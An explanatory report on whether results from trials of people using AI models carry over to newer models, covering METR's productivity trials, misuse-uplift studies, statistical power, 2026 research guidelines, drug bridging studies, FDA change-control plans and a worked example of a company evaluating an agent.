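Explanations of how an effect arises can go out of date too, but they show researchers what to check in a new model. In the British medical trial, people got little from capable models partly because they left out details the models needed. Without repeating the whole trial, researchers can test whether a new model asks for missing details.

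A ranking of two models is useful only while people can still choose between them, and it may differ for other tasks or users. Knowing why one model did better is more likely to help people with their next choice of model.

In August 2025 METR explained how it chose which finding from its first trial to emphasize. It thought people's poor estimates of their own speed-up were a "much more robust" finding than the slowdown, which it suspected might not hold for future models or other ways of working. The statistics supported this view, since the 95% interval for the slowdown began at 2%, close to no effect but 22 points from the 20% saving the programmers believed they had made.

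METR nevertheless put the slowdown in the title of its main graph. It had measured the slowdown, and playing it down would have been misleading if METR's own expectations about AI were wrong. METR also included details about the programmers and projects in the title and subtitle, because many readers of an earlier paper had applied its results to all tasks instead of only the software tasks it covered.

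A more general finding is more likely to stay true when the model is replaced, but it is less informative. If programmers began to underestimate how much AI helps them, "people misjudge how much AI helps them" would still be true, but "people overestimate how much AI helps them" would not. A manager can use the first statement as a reason not to rely on employees' estimates, but not to decide whether to adjust those estimates up or down.

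### Why do warnings outlast reassurance?

If a trial finds that a model helps people do something dangerous, its successors probably will too, because they are usually more capable. If a trial finds no such help, a successor may still provide it. Let e₁ be the effect of the tested model, e₂ the effect of its successor, and T the largest effect that a regulator will accept. If the successor helps at least as much as the tested model, then

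e₂ ≥ e₁

If e₁ is above T, e₂ must be too, but if e₁ is below T, e₂ could be on either side. Chen and Oberst's bounds follow the same pattern. A trial of a worse-performing model can provide a lower limit for a better one that gives the same output, but no useful upper limit.

The inequality also means that a null result for a strong model is reassuring about weaker ones. A developer therefore learns the most from a null result when it gives its strongest unreleased model, without safeguards, to participants who know how to use it.

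Even for the tested version, a null result from a small trial is weak evidence that the model has no effect. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a model doubles the odds of success at a dangerous task or has no effect. The trial has a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, as the eight-week biology trial did, and a 5% chance of a false positive. A positive result would raise the analyst's probability of a doubling from 50% to 88%, but a null result would lower it only to 40% (0.64/(0.64 + 0.95)).

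One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that a misuse study can cover only some of the ways to reach a harmful goal, so finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others. Another expected complete novices to gain little because they don't know how to use AI, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning. A null result can therefore become outdated as users learn, even if the model doesn't change.

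A warning may not apply to a successor with effective new safeguards. The earlier trial then shows what could happen if someone evades them.

A better comparator can also reduce the measured effect. Suppose 10% of novices complete a dangerous task with a search engine and 30% with a new model. Two years later, 30% succeed with free models and 40% with the latest commercial model. The latest model adds only 10 percentage points over the free models, while its predecessor added 20 over a search engine. Yet four times as many novices succeed with the latest model as with a search engine. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. A company deciding whether to release the latest model needs to know the 10-point increase, while a government planning its defences needs to know the 40% success rate.

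Assuming that a new model will help people at least as much as the old one is less safe when a study measures benefits than when it measures risks. Chen and Oberst warn that a model can become more accurate on average while getting worse for an important group of patients, so a hospital needs evidence about the new version even after a successful trial of the old one. A new model could also get worse at some dangerous tasks while improving on average, but a mistaken warning about danger usually does less harm than mistaken reassurance.

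### Designing a study to outlive its model

Chen and Oberst recommend testing several models in one trial, choosing ones that give different outputs for different patients and cover a range of reasonable performance. A new model is then more likely to resemble one that researchers have tested. However, dividing participants among more models makes each comparison less precise. With 300 participants in two equal groups, the 95% interval for the difference extends 0.23 standard deviations either way. If the same people are split equally between three models and a group without AI, each interval extends 0.32, and restoring the original precision would require 600 people.

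Groups without AI are also becoming harder to recruit and supervise. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites, and offering an amnesty afterwards so that people can admit to using AI and researchers can exclude their data. But the people who broke the rules may be those who found the tasks hardest, so excluding them can bias the result. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends first analysing all participants in the groups they were assigned to.

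When people refuse to work without AI, researchers can give the comparison group an older model, as METR did in its fixed-task pilot. They can then combine the result with earlier studies that compared the older model with no AI. If the old model reduces working time by 10% compared with no AI, and the new one reduces it by 30% compared with the old one, the total reduction is 37% (1 − 0.9 × 0.7). This assumes that the 10% figure still holds for the people in the second study, who may have become slower at working without AI. Errors also accumulate, so a chain of four comparisons, each with a standard error of about 5%, has a standard error of about 10%.

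Other choices have their own costs.

| Choice | Benefit for later use | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model version fixed | Researchers know which model produced the result and can use it again as a comparator | The developer must keep the version available, and participants miss updates they would normally get |
| Vary users and tasks deliberately | The results cover people and work that may be more common in the target | Each group is smaller, and specialists are expensive |
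| Record conversations and the result of each step | Researchers can see where people got stuck and try the same prompts on a new model | Participants must consent, may behave differently when observed, and may produce dangerous material that needs secure storage |
| Study a phased rollout | Researchers can observe real employees cheaply, since many companies introduce tools in stages anyway | The comparison is biased if managers start with the people likely to benefit most, and it ends when everyone has the tool |
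| Register forecasts in advance | Researchers learn how large their errors are when they apply old results to new models | Someone has to run the later study |
| Use AI agents as simulated participants in a pilot | Researchers can find faulty tasks before recruiting anyone | Agents may behave differently from people, so their results can't replace a trial |

One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested that, before a study begins, researchers ask experts and decision-makers how well its tasks represent the real problem and record what they think the possible results would imply. Researchers could extend this to the next model by publishing a predicted effect and a prediction interval before its release. If later results often fall outside such intervals, the method used to transfer findings produces intervals that are too narrow.

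### What do the 2026 guidelines require?

*Principles and Guidelines* contains 33 guidelines, adapted mostly from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. They rest on five principles: construct validity, internal validity, external validity, statistical evidence strong enough for the claim, and work that other people can check and repeat.

To make results easier to transfer, researchers should measure people's skill and experience with AI before assigning them to groups, and write down how they expect the AI to affect the outcome and what might go wrong. They should also state where readers should not apply the findings. They should say that generalization to a new model version is uncertain and requires either a new study or an explicit analysis of whether the findings transfer.

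The guidelines also set a stricter statistical standard for new causal claims about AI, a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. Under this standard, a study needs about 330 people instead of 200 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. This reduces false discoveries, but it can be a problem in safety research, because a study that stays at 200 people has only a 50% chance of detecting a dangerous effect of that size. The guidelines partly avoid this problem by asking researchers to report effect sizes with intervals and to treat p-values as degrees of evidence. A regulator should therefore check the largest effect the interval allows before taking a result that misses the threshold as reassuring.

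Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. Their creators acknowledge that some teams will find them demanding, but doubt that adopting only some would work, because the guidelines depend on one another. A team that follows all of them may also finish later, when the model is closer to being replaced.

### Can a small study update a large one?

Drug regulators faced a similar problem when companies wanted to use foreign trials. They often asked companies to repeat much of the research locally, in case a drug worked differently in the new population. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration published *Guidance on Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data*, known as ICH E5, which regulators from the European Union, Japan and the United States had agreed on. It starts from the premise that companies need not repeat the whole programme. Instead,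 they may need a bridging study, a smaller study in the new region that shows whether the foreign results apply there.

How much new evidence regulators need depends on the drug and the regions:

- If the drug is unlikely to act differently in different populations, and medical practice is similar, no bridging study may be necessary.
- If the drug is sensitive to such differences and the populations differ, but practice is similar and doctors know this class of drug, a study of a short-term biological response may be enough.
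- If medical practice differs, the class of drug is unfamiliar, or there are doubts about the dose, the company will usually need a controlled trial.

If the bridging study finds similar effects, regulators can rely on the foreign data. If a different dose produces similar benefits and risks, regulators can often use the data with an adjusted dose. If the study fails to confirm that the drug is safe and effective, the company needs further trials.

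A new AI model is a changed treatment, often for the same kind of people, whereas a drug stays the same when it enters a new country. To use the approach for language models, regulators would need equivalents for the properties that make a drug sensitive. The table lists some possible ones.

| Drug | Possible equivalent for a language model |
|---|---|
| A small change in dose greatly changes the effect | A small change in accuracy changes whether users check the answers |
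| The body breaks the drug down through a single pathway | Most of the benefit comes from help with one step of the task |
| Doctors already know this class of drug | Several earlier models of the same kind had similar effects on people |
| Medical practice differs | Users hand over whole tasks instead of asking questions |

By these standards, a minor update to a familiar chatbot might need only a short study of an intermediate outcome, such as whether users notice wrong answers. A first move from chatbots to agents would need a controlled trial.

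A bridging study can need more people than a new trial against no AI. Suppose an old model raised people's marks by 0.4 standard deviations, and a company wants to show that the new one is at most 0.2 worse. If the two models are equally good, the bridging study needs almost 800 people for an 80% chance of showing this with a 95% interval. A new trial against no AI needs only about 200 to detect an effect of 0.4, because that effect is twice the difference the bridging study has to rule out. The company can use fewer participants by measuring an intermediate outcome that responds more strongly. If the largest acceptable difference on that outcome is 0.5 standard deviations, about 125 people are enough. But the company then needs evidence that this surrogate outcome predicts the final marks.

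Rare effects still require large studies to detect. ICH E5 estimates that companies need about 300 patients to detect serious side effects that occur in around 1% of people. A study of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one such case (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The same calculation applies to studies of whether a new model enables 1% of novices to do something dangerous.

### Can developers get changes approved in advance?

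The FDA also lets makers of AI medical devices plan for updates. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes and the methods for developing and testing them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application. The maker can then introduce those changes without a new application for each one. Healthcare Dive notes that the changes must stay within the plan and the device's intended use. Most makers of AI devices don't use these plans, according to research described in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

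These plans suit changes that a device maker can describe beforehand, such as retraining a skin-lesion detector on more images. They are harder to write for a device built on another company's language model, because that company may change many properties of the model at once, and the device maker doesn't choose when.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the discussion paper contains 26 questions for public comment and is not yet draft guidance. According to a law firm's summary, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the maker would have to evaluate the finished device because testing the underlying model alone is not enough. The FDA also asks how makers could detect and respond to changes in that model, for instance through contracts or technical controls.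 One option is for a modified device to be "re-benchmarked against the same capabilities", as quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*.

Since a benchmark can't show whether users still notice wrong answers, a plan for a language model would need to specify which changes require a study with people. For an assistant that tells customer support agents which of 30 standard problems a message describes, the plan could allow a new version if it picks the same problem for at least 95% of stored messages and experts find no increase in serious errors. The plan could require a short study with support agents if more than 5% of the choices change, and a new trial if the assistant starts to write replies or act on its own.

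### The Validity Case

In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) propose that institutions write a document called a Validity Case to justify each important claim they base on AI. It is designed mainly for judgements about individuals, such as when an employer uses an AI score to reject an applicant. The institution must state the claim, provide evidence for it, and explain why that evidence applies to the people and setting in question. It must also name who answers challenges and list the changes, including a new model, that require a new assessment.

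An assessor can reach one of four findings:

- The claim has no defensible meaning, so the institution must reformulate or withdraw it.
- The claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient, so the institution must collect more, narrow the use, or wait.
- The evidence supports a limited use, and the institution may proceed within those limits.
- The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails, so the institution must stop relying on it and review past decisions.

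Mukundan and colleagues accept randomized trials as strong evidence that using an AI system improves an outcome, but only for the combination of model, people and working methods in the trial. For example, a trial may show that AI-written summaries save doctors time without showing that the summaries preserve the medical facts. Nobody has tested the Validity Case in practice, and its creators warn that a completed template guarantees nothing. It can still help someone who wants to apply an old result to a new model, because the claim that the result carries over also needs evidence.

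### May a company use the 8% figure for an agent?

Suppose a company's consultants and analysts use a chat model, and the company is considering a late-2026 agent that is two years newer. Merali found that people finished professional tasks 8% faster for each year of progress in chat models. The company might therefore expect the agent to save 15% of working time (1 − 0.92²).

The first problem is that the 8% may include the benefit of having any AI model at all, and the company's staff already have one. Among participants who had a model, Merali found no clear time saving from models trained with more compute.

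There is also no overlap, because nobody in the study used an agent.

The company's employees may not know when the agent will help, so 15% isn't necessarily a cautious estimate, even though they could ignore the agent's new abilities and use it as a chatbot. Programmers in METR's first trial took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they were free not to use it.

The saving could also be much larger than 15%. The newer model in METR's pilot saved 45% of working time, though only on a single programming task.

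The claim that the agent will save 15% therefore falls under the second finding, because it is meaningful but lacks sufficient evidence. When several possibilities remain credible, Mukundan and colleagues ask whether the same action would be justified under all of them. Suppose an hour of work costs the company $60, each employee spends 100 hours a month on suitable tasks, and the agent costs $200 a month more than the chat model. The agent pays for itself if it saves at least 3.3% of that time. It is worth buying if the saving is 15% or 45%, but not if it is zero, so the company needs its own evidence.

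A trial could be fairly small. Forty employees each list 20 tasks and estimate how long each will take. The company then randomly assigns each task to be done with either the old chat model or the agent. If task times typically differ from these estimates by about 50%, and the agent's effect varies between employees by about 15 points, the 95% interval for the time saved will extend roughly 8 points either way. A measured saving of 15% would be enough to justify the purchase, but 5% would not settle whether to buy.

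The company should record the 15% forecast before the trial begins so it can check how well the old result transferred. It should measure both employees' active time and the total time to finish each task, because an agent may work alone for long periods. Graders who don't know which tool produced the work should also assess its quality, since better drafts did not lead to better final work in Merali's study. If the company keeps the tasks, the recorded conversations and access to the agent's current version, it can compare the next version with the current one.
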